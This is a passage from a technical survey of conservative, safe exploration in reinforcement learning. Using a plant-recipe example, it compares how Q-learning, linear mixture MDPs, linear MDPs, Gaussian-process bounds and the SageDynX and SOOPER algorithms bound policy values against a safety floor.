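Predicting the total reward directly would avoid the accumulation of errors. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares direct prediction with step-by-step simulation for total rewards between 0 and 1. Simulation can add an error of up to $H$ times the error per step, with a maximum of 1, while direct prediction has no factor of $H$. But the guarantee for direct prediction assumes a limit on the predictor's error that holds for every candidate, and a conservative learner would still have to prove that limit.

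### Neural networks have no proven radius

Engineers usually model large environments with neural networks, which can generalise from one state to another but add a new source of error. A table can represent any transition probabilities, so it can represent the true environment if the state includes everything relevant. A particular network can represent only some transition probabilities, and training may not find the best fit among them. No formula like Weissman's gives the distance between a trained network and the true transition probabilities from the number of observations alone.

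A common substitute for a radius is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data. The networks should agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. But disagreement only measures how far their predictions are from each other, so it can be small even when they are all wrong in the same way.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared the disagreement within an existing ensemble of five predictors with the ensemble's errors on recorded data from a four-legged robot. This disagreement penalizes the reward when a policy learns inside the model. Over 100-step forecasts, it ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors lay within one standard deviation, when about 68% should have.

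Part of the problem was that the software passed the group's average prediction to every member at each step, so their differences couldn't build up as the errors did. When each member continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. The members also shared part of their network, which limited what they could disagree about. Singh then rescaled the original disagreement using nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This corrected the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, and large errors matter most for a safety check. The results come from one robot with one gait, and the penalty's developers had not claimed it was a calibrated interval.

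Good average calibration would not be enough either, because a model can still be badly calibrated in rare, dangerous situations, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns.

Some methods use the model only where the ensemble is certain enough. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, but it assumes that the model is accurate in that region and sets the region's limits heuristically. Zhang and colleagues include the video model's error as a term in their analysis of the robot planner but do not assume that the error is small, so they describe the result as an error decomposition, not a performance guarantee.

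### Why the safety check suffers more than the search

A search for good policies can often work with an imperfect model, because it only has to rank the candidates roughly correctly, and running an overrated policy produces data that correct the mistake. The safety check compares a policy's estimated value with the floor, so the scale of the estimate must also be right. If the check overrates a policy, the learner loses reward by running it before the mistake is corrected.

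MuZero plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model, and its search succeeds even though the model evaluates new policies poorly. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on two control tasks and one Atari game. The more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, the less accurately the model predicted its value. Planning still performed much better than the policy network alone. The search favours actions that the policy network already recommends, and the model is more accurate for those. If the learner is to try very different policies, a safety check has to evaluate those policies too.

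Choosing the most promising candidate also makes errors more likely to matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy optimised against a model can exploit the model's errors.

Suppose the plant compares 100 new recipes that each have a true value of 0.50, below the floor of 0.54. The model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the plant subtracts 0.082 from each estimate to get a 95% lower bound. A recipe chosen before the plant sees the estimates passes the check less than 1% of the time, but the recipe with the highest estimate passes 52% of the time. A valid plausible set prevents this, but an ensemble's error bars don't, even if each is correct for a policy chosen in advance.

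### Why optimistic Q-learning doesn't fill the gap

Model-free methods don't estimate transition probabilities, so they may look like a way around these problems. Q-learning stores one number for each state, action and step, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, made it optimistic by adding a bonus $b_n$ that shrinks as the number of visits $n$ grows. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the learner updates its estimate to

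$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\big[r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s') + b_n\big], \qquad \eta_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

where $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest estimate for any action in the next state, capped at $H$.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the learner stores about 100,000 numbers instead of 100 million transition probabilities. For long runs, the better of the two versions has regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the total number of steps. This is within a factor of $\sqrt H$ of the best possible. Q-learning therefore has a strong guarantee as a way to search for good policies in tabular environments.

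With high probability, all the algorithm's estimates are at least as high as the optimal values. As in Azar and colleagues' analysis, the proof only needs to cover the next-state values of the optimal policy. It therefore gives no lower bound on the value of an arbitrary policy, and an upper bound on the best policy's value can't rule out that the candidate policy is terrible.

A lower bound on the optimal value wouldn't help either. Daoudi and colleagues observe that methods based on Q-learning can bound the optimal value from both sides without being able to evaluate the policy the learner wants to run. In the plant, the usual recipe is worth at least 0.6, so the best policy is too, even if the new recipe spoils every batch.

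The learner could estimate the candidate policy's own value by changing the update to use the candidate's action in the next state instead of the best one. But the candidate changes as the learner improves, and Q-learning discards each transition after one use. To evaluate a new candidate, the learner would have to keep the old transitions and process them again. In the tabular case, the stored transitions contain everything needed to estimate the model, and the lower bound again has to cover every policy the data might suggest.

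Under the cumulative condition, a learner can use Q-learning safely without evaluating any policy by first building up a budget large enough to cover the regret that Q-learning may cause, as in Yang and colleagues' Budget-Exploration. In large environments, this takes too long. Suppose there are again 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, each baseline episode adds 0.6 to the budget, and the best policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Under Jin and colleagues' simpler regret bound, of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, the learner then needs about 260 million baseline episodes, even ignoring the bound's constant and logarithm.

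### What a replacement needs

Another kind of plausible set could do the work of the tabular one in a large environment if it met three requirements.

1. The class of environments must contain the true one. A table satisfies this by allowing any transition probabilities. A narrower class needs less data, but the reason for believing that it contains the truth has to come from outside the data, for example from the physics of the system.
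2. The radius must have a proof and become small enough with the data the learner can realistically collect. Tables have the proof but need too many visits. An ensemble's disagreement may shrink quickly, but nobody has proved that the truth lies within it.
3. The learner must be able to compute the best and worst cases. This is quick for a table. For a neural network, it would have to search for weights that fit the data and make the policy perform as badly as possible, and such a search can stop before it reaches the true minimum. If the search for the best case stops too early, the learner may miss a promising policy. If the search for the worst case stops too early, the pessimistic value is too high and an unsafe policy may pass the check.

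## Linear mixture environments, and how linear MDPs differ

A linear mixture MDP has far fewer unknown numbers than a table. The learner starts with several complete models of the environment and assumes that the truth is a blend of them in unknown proportions:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\,P_i(s' \mid s,a).$$

The learner knows the component models $P_1,\dots,P_d$ but not the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$. The weights are the same for every state and action, so a set of plausible environments can be described by a set of plausible weights.

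Suppose the plant buys material from suppliers A and B and stores it together, so nobody knows which kind goes into a batch. Engineers have a reliable simulator for each kind. The only unknown is the share $w$ of batches made with A's material.

| | A's material | B's material | Blend with $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe: fine, mediocre, spoiled | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 |
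| Value of the new recipe | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Value of the usual recipe | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The new recipe is worth $0.3 + 0.5w$. If the learner's estimate of $w$ is $0.6 \pm 0.1$, the value lies between 0.55 and 0.65. The pessimistic value, 0.55, is above the floor of 0.54, so the recipe passes the check.

In this model, unlike in a tabular one, usual batches provide information about the new recipe, because both recipes use the same material. If the plant's records show that the average value of a usual batch is between 0.575 and 0.625, then $w$ must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,100 usual batches give that accuracy with a failure probability of 0.001. The plant could then approve the new recipe without ever trying it. Trials of the new recipe are four times as informative, because the simulators' predictions differ twice as much for it, so about 1,520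 trials would give the same interval.

The reduction in data needed grows with the size of the environment. If two component models differ by 0.5 at every state-action pair, a total of 1,520 transitions is enough, whether they come from one pair or 10,000. An L1 ball of similar accuracy needs 1,760 visits to each pair, even with only three possible next states.

Component models need not be simulators. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a queueing network with unknown arrival and service rates. In a single queue with arrival rate $\lambda$ and service rate $\mu$, someone joins during a short time $\Delta t$ with probability about $\lambda\,\Delta t$, and someone leaves with probability about $\mu\,\Delta t$. These probabilities are linear in the two rates, whatever the length of the queue, so observing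 an arrival when three people are waiting helps predict what happens when 300 are waiting.

Tabular MDPs are also linear mixtures, with a separate component for every possible transition. But then $d = S^2A$, which is 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. The approach saves data only when a few components are enough.

### Value-targeted regression

Ayoub and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL-VTR, estimates the weights by checking how well each component predicts the next state's value, though a learner could also use predictions of the next state itself.

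1. Before the episode, the learner computes optimistic values $V$ for all states, as in the tabular method.
2. At each step, it asks every component model for the average of $V$ over the next states. These $d$ predictions form a list, $\phi_V(s,a)$.
3. It observes the actual next state $s'$ and records its value, $y = V(s')$.
4. After the episode, it looks for the weights whose blend of the predictions comes closest to the recorded values.

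The true average of $V$ over the next states is exactly $\theta \cdot \phi_V(s,a)$, so this is an ordinary linear regression:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\left\{ \lambda\,\|\theta\|^2 + \sum_{j} \big(\theta\cdot\phi_j - y_j\big)^2 \right\}.$$

The small penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ keeps the solution stable when there are few data. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate:

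$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le \beta^2, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^{\top}.$$

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data distinguish between weights and wide in the others. For any new list of predictions $\phi$, the plausible averages are

$$\hat\theta\cdot\phi \;\pm\; \beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}.$$

The pseudocode for UCRL-VTR in *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the upper end of this range as an exploration bonus.

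Using values as targets lets the learner ignore details that don't affect the reward. Ayoub and colleagues showed this in a two-step test environment called WideTree, where the first action determines the reward and the second only determines which of several end states with that same reward the learner reaches. UCRL-VTR quickly found a good policy even though its model of the second step stayed poor. An optimistic learner that estimated next-state frequencies was much slower because it kept exploring the irrelevant transitions.

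Ayoub and colleagues give UCRL-VTR's regret as at most of order $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, ignoring logarithms, where $T$ is the total number of steps. (Their theorem assumes the same transitions at every step and implies a bound smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$.) The number of states doesn't appear in either bound.

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, reduce the regret bound to order $dH\sqrt T$ when $d \ge H$ and the run is long enough, and prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR+, gives less weight to observations where the next state's value has high variance. It estimates this variance with a second regression that uses the squared values as targets. *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2022)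 refines the weighting to obtain a bound that hardly depends on episode length.

As in the tabular case, the constants in the proofs are large. With $\delta = 0.05$, finding the new recipe's value to within 0.05 would take more than 200 million trials using the radius in Zhou and colleagues' theorem, compared with 1,520 using the direct calculation above.

### A conservative version

Daoudi and colleagues knew of no conservative algorithm for linear mixture MDPs but thought Garcelon and colleagues' approach would extend to them. No such extension seems to have appeared since. The later algorithms of Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have guarantees only for tabular environments.

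Yang and colleagues' two-stage plan gives a crude version of conservative exploration. It makes any learner with a regret bound conservative by running the baseline first. For example, an environment might have 10 components and 10 steps per episode, with a baseline that adds 0.6 to the budget per episode and a best policy that earns 1 more than the baseline. UCRL-VTR+ would then need about 385,000 baseline episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under the same conditions, Q-learning with 1,000 states and 10 actions would need 260 million.

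A check before each episode could allow exploration sooner. The following sketch is an inference from the published methods, and it has no full proof or test behind it. To evaluate a candidate policy $\pi$, the learner works backwards from the end of the episode and subtracts the allowance that UCRL-VTR adds:

$$\underline V_h(s) = \max\left\{0,\; r(s,a) + \hat\theta\cdot\underline\phi(s,a) - \beta\sqrt{\underline\phi(s,a)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\underline\phi(s,a)}\right\}, \qquad a = \pi_h(s),$$

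where $\underline\phi$ lists the components' predictions of the pessimistic value $\underline V_{h+1}$. If the true weights are in the ellipsoid, this is a valid lower bound for every policy, by the same argument as in the tabular case. The price of covering every policy now depends on the number of components instead of the number of states.

However, the bound may never become tight. UCRL-VTR learns to predict optimistic values, so its ellipsoid narrows only in the directions needed to predict those values, and the pessimistic calculation may depend on other directions.

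Suppose a batch made with the new recipe comes out either firm or soft, and the plant then dries it. A firm batch always sells for 1.0. Nobody has dried a soft one, so its value could be anything from 0 to 1.0. One component model predicts that every batch will be firm, and the other predicts that every batch will be soft. In fact, every batch is firm.

Optimistically, firm and soft batches are both worth 1.0. Both models therefore predict a value of 1.0, and every trial confirms both predictions, so the learner never finds out which model is right. Pessimistically, a soft batch is worth 0, so the new recipe's pessimistic value stays at 0 even after a thousand perfect batches. The plant would have to keep making nine usual batches for every trial.

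A second regression, with pessimistic values as targets, solves the problem in this example. The models now predict 1.0 and 0, the learner observes 1.0 every time, and the weight moves to the correct model. Both regressions estimate the same true weights, so the learner can keep an ellipsoid for each and split the failure probability equally between them. It must compute the pessimistic targets before the episode starts, so that they don't depend on that episode's outcomes.

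With this addition, the usual argument about regression errors seems to apply to the pessimistic values too. Over $n$ exploratory episodes, the gaps between the policies' true and pessimistic values would add up to order $\sqrt n$. The tabular proof needed this bound to limit the number of baseline episodes.

Existing work supports parts of the idea. Ayoub and colleagues note that their proofs can accommodate additional targets, and a version they tested with both values and next states performed about as well as the version with values alone. Next-state targets would also solve the plant's problem, since no soft batch ever appears, but they would require the learner to model details that may not matter. Value targets carry a practical risk, since MuZero trains its model on them and that model evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly.

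### Constrained versions allow early violations

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies linear mixtures with a separate utility whose expected total must reach a threshold. Its algorithm, OPDOP, runs one value-targeted regression for the reward and another for the utility, then combines the two values using an adjustable weight on the utility. When the estimated utility falls below the threshold, OPDOP raises the weight so that later policies favour utility more.

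OPDOP shows that a learner can run separate regressions for separate value functions, but it doesn't provide a safety check. Both of its estimates are optimistic, so a policy may appear to meet the threshold when it doesn't. It also has no baseline, and its first policy picks actions at random.

Ding and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in utility is at most of order $dH^{2.5}\sqrt T$. The average shortfall per episode shrinks to zero, but the bound gives little protection in early episodes. With two components and 10 steps, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it allows the largest possible shortfall in each of the first 40,000 episodes.

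### Three practical limits

The component models must be right, and this matters more than in the tabular case because the learner may approve actions it has never tried. Suppose the new recipe reacts with the equipment in a way that neither simulator includes, and its true value is 0.40. The learner believes the recipe is worth at least 0.55 and adds 0.01 to the budget for every batch, while the plant falls 0.14 below the floor. It would take about 150 batches for the average to fall short of 0.55 by clearly more than chance would explain. A cautious operator could require some trials, counted against the budget, before relying on the simulators. Ayoub and colleagues say that a larger ellipsoid can allow for a true environment slightly outside the class, but they leave the details to later work.

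The learner must also compute the average value of the next state under each component model. This is easy in the plant, which has three outcomes, but not in an environment with millions of states. Zhou and colleagues assume a routine that calculates these averages or estimates them by sampling. Sampling adds another error, which the learner has to subtract in its safety check. To bring this error below 0.01 for values between 0 and 1, with a failure probability of 0.001, the learner needs about 38,000 simulated transitions for each component at each state-action pair it evaluates.

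The third difficulty is planning. The plausible set is not rectangular, because all states share the same weights and choosing the worst weights for one state fixes them for all the others. Over several steps, the weights multiply each other, so a policy's value is a polynomial in them and its minimum can be hard to find. Ayoub and colleagues describe exact optimistic planning as intractable in general. With two components, the learner could try a fine grid of weights, but the grid's size grows exponentially with the number of components.

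UCRL-VTR+ avoids this by choosing the most favourable weights separately for each state and action. Zhou and colleagues show that this doesn't worsen the order of the regret. Choosing the least favourable weights separately keeps a lower bound valid but can make it much looser. Suppose the plant also makes a second product that works better with B's material and is worth $0.8-0.5w$. An episode consists of one batch of each product, with the new recipe used for the original one. The total value is then 1.1 for every possible $w$. If $w$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, separate worst cases give $0.55+0.45 = 1.00$. The policy therefore fails a check with a floor of 1.08 for the two batches, although it meets that floor for every possible $w$.

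### Linear MDPs

Linear MDPs reverse what is known and what is unknown. The learner knows $d$ features of each state and action, $\phi_1(s,a),\dots,\phi_d(s,a)$, and assumes that

$$p_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\rho_{h,i}.$$

The functions $\mu_{h,i}$ of the next state and the numbers $\rho_{h,i}$ are unknown. Yang and colleagues call these environments low-rank MDPs, but other papers use that name when the learner also has to discover the features. According to Ding and colleagues, linear MDPs and linear mixtures both include all tabular MDPs, but neither class contains the other.

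In the plant, the operators would measure the proportion of each supplier's material in a recipe but have no simulator for either material. The proportions are the features, and the distribution of outcomes for each material is unknown.

In general, the learner can't estimate such a model in full. With 1,000 possible next states, each function $\mu_{h,i}$ consists of 1,000 unknown numbers, and with continuous states it has infinitely many. But a policy's value depends only on averages. For any list of next-state values $V$,

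$$\sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{s'}\mu_{h,i}(s')\,V(s').$$

The learner needs only the $d$ numbers $m_i$, not the functions that determine them. The expected future reward of every policy is therefore linear in the features. If batches made entirely with A's material are worth 0.8 and those made entirely with B's are worth 0.3, a recipe with 60% of A's material and 40% of B's is worth 0.60, whatever the probabilities of fine, mediocre and spoiled batches.

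### Reversing the exploration bonus

Yang and colleagues' conservative algorithm for linear MDPs starts from LSVI-UCB, an optimistic algorithm by Chi Jin and colleagues. LSVI-UCB works backwards from the last step. At each step, it takes all stored transitions and fits a linear function of the features to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty. Yang and colleagues obtain a lower bound by subtracting the bonus instead:

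$$\underline Q_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\hat w_h - \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_j \phi(s_j,a_j)\,\phi(s_j,a_j)^{\top}.$$

Here $\hat w_h$ is the regression estimate and $j$ indexes the stored transitions at step $h$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ depends only on the features of the visited states and actions, not on the regression targets, so data that narrow the optimistic estimate also narrow the pessimistic one. The learner has to repeat the regression with pessimistic targets, but it can reuse the stored transitions.

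The lower bound is only partly symmetric with the upper bound, although Yang and colleagues justify it by symmetry. The upper bound uses the best action in the next state, while the safety check needs the candidate policy's action. The regression targets also depend on the same data as the estimates, so the proof has to cover every list of values the algorithm might produce. A sufficiently fine grid of value functions is enough for the upper bound. But the candidate policy can switch abruptly from one action to another when the estimates change slightly, and its value may then jump in a way the grid argument doesn't cover. A policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with the estimates would probably avoid the problem with a small loss of reward.

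If the lower bound holds, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K} + \frac{d^3H^4\,\Delta_0}{\alpha V^{\pi_b}\left(\alpha V^{\pi_b}+\Delta_0\right)},$$

ignoring logarithms. The extra term for being conservative is $dH$ times larger than in Yang and colleagues' lower bound, a factor of 100 for 10 features and 10 steps. They point out that the best possible regret in linear MDPs was an open question even without a conservative condition.

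The two-stage plan doesn't need a lower bound for each policy, so it avoids the problem with the symmetry argument. With 10 features and the same figures as before, it needs about 2.6 million baseline episodes. This number doesn't depend on the number of states. It is about seven times the number for the linear mixture, but a hundredth of the number for Q-learning.

### What the result assumes about the baseline

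In Yang and colleagues' formal set-up, running the baseline gives a reward equal to its known value and immediately ends the episode. The baseline therefore doesn't have to fit the linear model, but its episodes provide no data.

This can waste a lot of information. Suppose the plant's usual recipe contains 60% of A's material and is worth 0.6, and a new recipe contains 80%. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unknown values of batches made entirely from A's or B's material, both between 0 and 1. The learner knows from the usual recipe that $0.6a+0.4b = 0.6$, so the new recipe's value, $0.8a+0.2b$, must lie between 0.47 and 0.80. Its first trial would take about 0.07 from the budget, which the learner can earn with 1.2 usual batches. A learner that ignores the baseline's data starts with a pessimistic value of 0 and needs nine usual batches before it can try the new recipe.

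### What this means for the claimed restriction

Daoudi and colleagues claim that a provably good model is possible only in restricted cases. That is consistent with these results, since the transitions of a linear MDP can't in general be learned in full. But conservative exploration needs reliable bounds on policy values, and those don't always require a complete model. The two-stage plan gives a conservative algorithm for linear MDPs with infinitely many states.

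The result also weakens Daoudi and colleagues' objection to methods based on Q-learning. In a linear MDP, a learner that stores the transitions it observes can evaluate an arbitrary policy by regression, without estimating transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues' paper predates the algorithm that Daoudi and colleagues call the first model-free algorithm for conservative exploration.

Linear MDPs may even allow a safety guarantee for every episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) combines an optimistic reward estimate with a pessimistic estimate of a separate utility and starts from a known safe policy. In a linear bandit, the learner can use a safe action's feature vector to ensure that the set of permitted choices is never empty. A policy in a linear MDP may be a complicated function of the state with no such vector, so the paper first develops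 a bandit method that doesn't need one.

Linear MDPs are more general than tabular MDPs, but they still don't cover many real systems. Yang and colleagues' version requires a finite number of actions, features supplied in advance, and rewards and transitions that are exactly linear in those features. Nobody knows a short list of features with that property for a walking robot or a hospital patient, and a large error in the assumed features could make the lower bound invalid without making it looser.

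## Checking safety in continuous environments

Nobody can list exact features for a walking robot, but engineers often know the weaker fact that similar actions in similar states lead to similar results. Given a numerical limit on how much the results can differ, a learner can build a plausible set for a continuous environment. The alternative is to evaluate policies directly from recorded episodes, without modelling the environment. Researchers have proved safety guarantees for both approaches, but most of the versions they tested differ from the ones they proved safe.

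### Error bounds from smoothness

Suppose the plant can make the new recipe at any temperature. It has made 440 batches at 60°C, with an average value of 0.62. Without further assumptions, these batches provide no information about 65°C.

Gaussian process regression supplies the missing link through a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how closely the results at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is $k(z,z') = e^{-(z-z')^2/2\ell^2}$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far the resemblance extends. Given results $y$ at inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the method computes an estimate $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $s(z)$ for every input $z$:

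$$\mu(z) = \mathbf k(z)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad s^2(z) = k(z,z)-\mathbf k(z)^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k(z).$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, $\mathbf k(z)$ contains those between $z$ and each past input, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise.

To turn the standard deviation into a guarantee, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a bound by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. If the norm of the true function $f$ is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

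$$|f(z)-\mu(z)| \le \sqrt{\beta}\,s(z), \qquad \sqrt\beta = B+\sqrt{\ln\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K)+2\ln\frac{m}{\delta}},$$

for every input and after any number of observations. The norm measures how large and how rough the function is, and $m$ is the number of quantities to predict.

The plant example uses a length scale of 30 degrees, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.001$, and assumes that the difference between a batch's average value and 0.5 has a norm of at most 0.5. The bound gives $0.62 \pm 0.12$ at 60°C. The margin grows to 0.21 at 61°C and 0.85 at 65°C, where the bound excludes no possible value.

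The formula gives a wider interval than its assumptions require. With these figures, the limit on the norm keeps the average value from changing by more than about 0.017 per degree. Adding five degrees of change to the margin at 60°C gives $0.62 \pm 0.21$ at 65°C. The plant can use the narrower of the two intervals, or narrow the Gaussian process interval by spreading its trials over several temperatures.

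The data can't confirm $B$. If the recipe fails in a narrow band around 63°C, trials at 60°C and 65°C may look perfectly normal.

### From dynamics to a pessimistic value

For a dynamical system, the learner fits one function for each coordinate of the next state. The plausible set contains all dynamics that stay within a margin $e(z) = \sqrt\beta\,s(z)$ of the fitted functions at every input $z$, where $e$ is the largest margin over the coordinates. The limits at different inputs are independent, as they are for L1 balls in a tabular MDP.

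Errors in the dynamics can grow along a trajectory. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step under the policy can multiply the distance between two states, and $L_r$ the fastest rate at which the reward can change with the state. If the true system and the learner's estimate start together and receive the same noise, their distance at step $h$ is at most the sum of the earlier margins, each multiplied by $L$ for every step since. A policy's true value over $H$ steps is therefore at least

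$$V^{\pi}(\mu) - L_r\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}L^{\,h-1-i}\,e(x_i,u_i)\right],$$

where $V^{\pi}(\mu)$ is the policy's value under the estimated dynamics and $x_i$ and $u_i$ are the states and actions that occur there. This does the same job as subtracting a bonus in a table, and a conservative learner could compare the result with its floor.

Prajapat and colleagues use a bound of this kind to decide when to stop exploring. Their printed version multiplies the margin at step $i$ by $L^i$. This seems to be a mistake, because when $L$ is above 1 it gives the least weight to the earliest errors, which have the most time to grow. This factor affects the guarantee about the final reward but not the safety of exploration.

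### Planning that is safe under every plausible dynamics

In Prajapat and colleagues' problem, the system runs once, without resets, and its state and controls must stay within known limits at every step. This constraint is different from a floor on average reward.

The learner must start in a safe set, a region where a known policy can keep the system under all plausible dynamics. It must also be able to travel between any two states of this region within a fixed number of steps. The noise must have a known maximum size, and the dynamics, rewards and policies must not change too abruptly.

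When the dynamics are uncertain, the learner can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to learn about. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something either way. If the real trajectory stays close to the plan, the learner reaches that state. If the trajectory departs from the plan by more than noise can explain, the learner must have passed through other states where its model was inaccurate, and it now has data from them.

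Their algorithm, SageDynX, repeats the following steps.

1. Find the highest reward that any policy could earn under the most favourable plausible dynamics.
2. Find the highest reward that the learner can already guarantee with a policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics.
3. If the two are close enough, return to the safe set and stop exploring.
4. Otherwise, plan a route that obeys the limits and ends in the safe set under every plausible dynamics. Under at least one of them, the route must also pass through a state and action where the model is still too uncertain.
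5. Follow the route until it has provided an informative measurement, update the model and plan again from there.

The learner can move from one plan to the next without going back to the safe set, as long as it has a plan that would take it there. If it finds no useful route from its current position, it returns to the safe set and looks for one from there.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never breaks a limit, and exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds. The final policy's reward over the planning horizon then falls short of the best safe policy's reward by at most a constant times a chosen tolerance. This comparison excludes safe policies that the learner could reach only by way of unsafe ones. The reward guarantee also assumes that the learner already knows the dynamics inside the safe set accurately.

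The tolerance can't be arbitrarily small if there is noise. The learner has to accept a model error that includes the noise limit multiplied by a sum of powers, $1+\Lambda+\Lambda^2+\dots$, with one term for each step of the plan. $\Lambda$ is $L$ plus the rate at which the model's uncertainty can change between states. For the 31-step plans in the experiments, this sum is 31 if $\Lambda = 1$, about 180 if $\Lambda = 1.1$ and about 575,000 if $\Lambda = 1.5$. Safety doesn't depend on this sum, but in an unstable system the guarantee of a near-optimal policy may be too weak to be useful.

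Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs. They say their upper bound matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors for the kernel in the plant example. Ignoring constants, these factors amount to about 900,000 in a system with six state dimensions and a tolerance of 0.01.

### What the simulated drone and car showed

SageDynX had to fly a simulated drone along a heart-shaped path in a steady wind that its model didn't include, drive a car around an oval track, and swing a pendulum to a target without hitting a wall. In the first two tasks, it had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that never collected new data and one that explored first and optimised afterwards. Regret is the distance from the path of a controller given the true dynamics. The results are averages over 10 runs. Neither the drone nor the car broke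 a limit. Each control computation for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

These experiments don't satisfy the conditions of the theorem. Checking a plan against every plausible dynamics is impossible in practice, so the program checked it against dynamics drawn at random from the model, using 15 samples for the drone and the car and 50 for the pendulum. The theory allows such sampling if the planner also keeps a safety distance from every limit, but the experiments left this out. The researchers instead adjusted the number of samples until the constraints held, which an operator can't do on a real system without risking violations.

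The distance matters because the true dynamics could carry the drone further towards a wall than any of the 15 samples. If they were one more random draw from the same model, the chance of this would be 1 in 16 for a given wall at a given moment. Even then, the drone would hit the wall only if the plan also passed very close to it, which may be why no collisions occurred.

### Handing over to a safe policy partway through

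A learner with a trusted policy does not have to plan a route back to a safe set. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm in which the learner explores until continuing might be unsafe, then follows the trusted policy for the rest of the episode. This policy, called the prior policy, may come from a simulator or from previously recorded data.

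The constraint limits the expected total cost of each episode to a budget $d$. Costs that occur later count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Before each action $a_t$, the learner checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau + \gamma^{t}\,\overline Q(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $\overline Q$ is an upper bound on the cost of taking the action now and following the prior policy from then on.

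Suppose the budget is 10, there is no discounting and the learner has already incurred a cost of 4. An exploratory action would cost 1.5, and the prior policy would then cost at most 3.5 on average. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the learner may take the action. If the next exploratory action fails the check, the learner hands control to the prior policy, whose cost the previous check already included. The proof requires this handover to be final, but the printed rule repeats the check at every step, so an implementation has to add this condition.

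To compute $\overline Q$ without searching for the worst plausible dynamics, the learner simulates the estimated dynamics and adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step. The learner also chooses the exploratory policy in simulation. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check would fail, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still collect. It therefore learns to avoid handing control to the prior policy when it can do better by itself. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make the check less strict later.

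If cost were defined as one minus reward and the prior policy were the baseline, SOOPER would be a conservative learner for continuous environments, with a guarantee for every episode, as in StepMix.

The theory assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound for the dynamics and known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs change. The prior policy must stay within the budget under every model plausible at the start. From every state, including those it would never visit on its own, it must also cost no more than the best safe policy. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. The regret after $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information the data could provide about the dynamics. This bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about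 $N^{1/7}$, so the dynamics must be very smooth.

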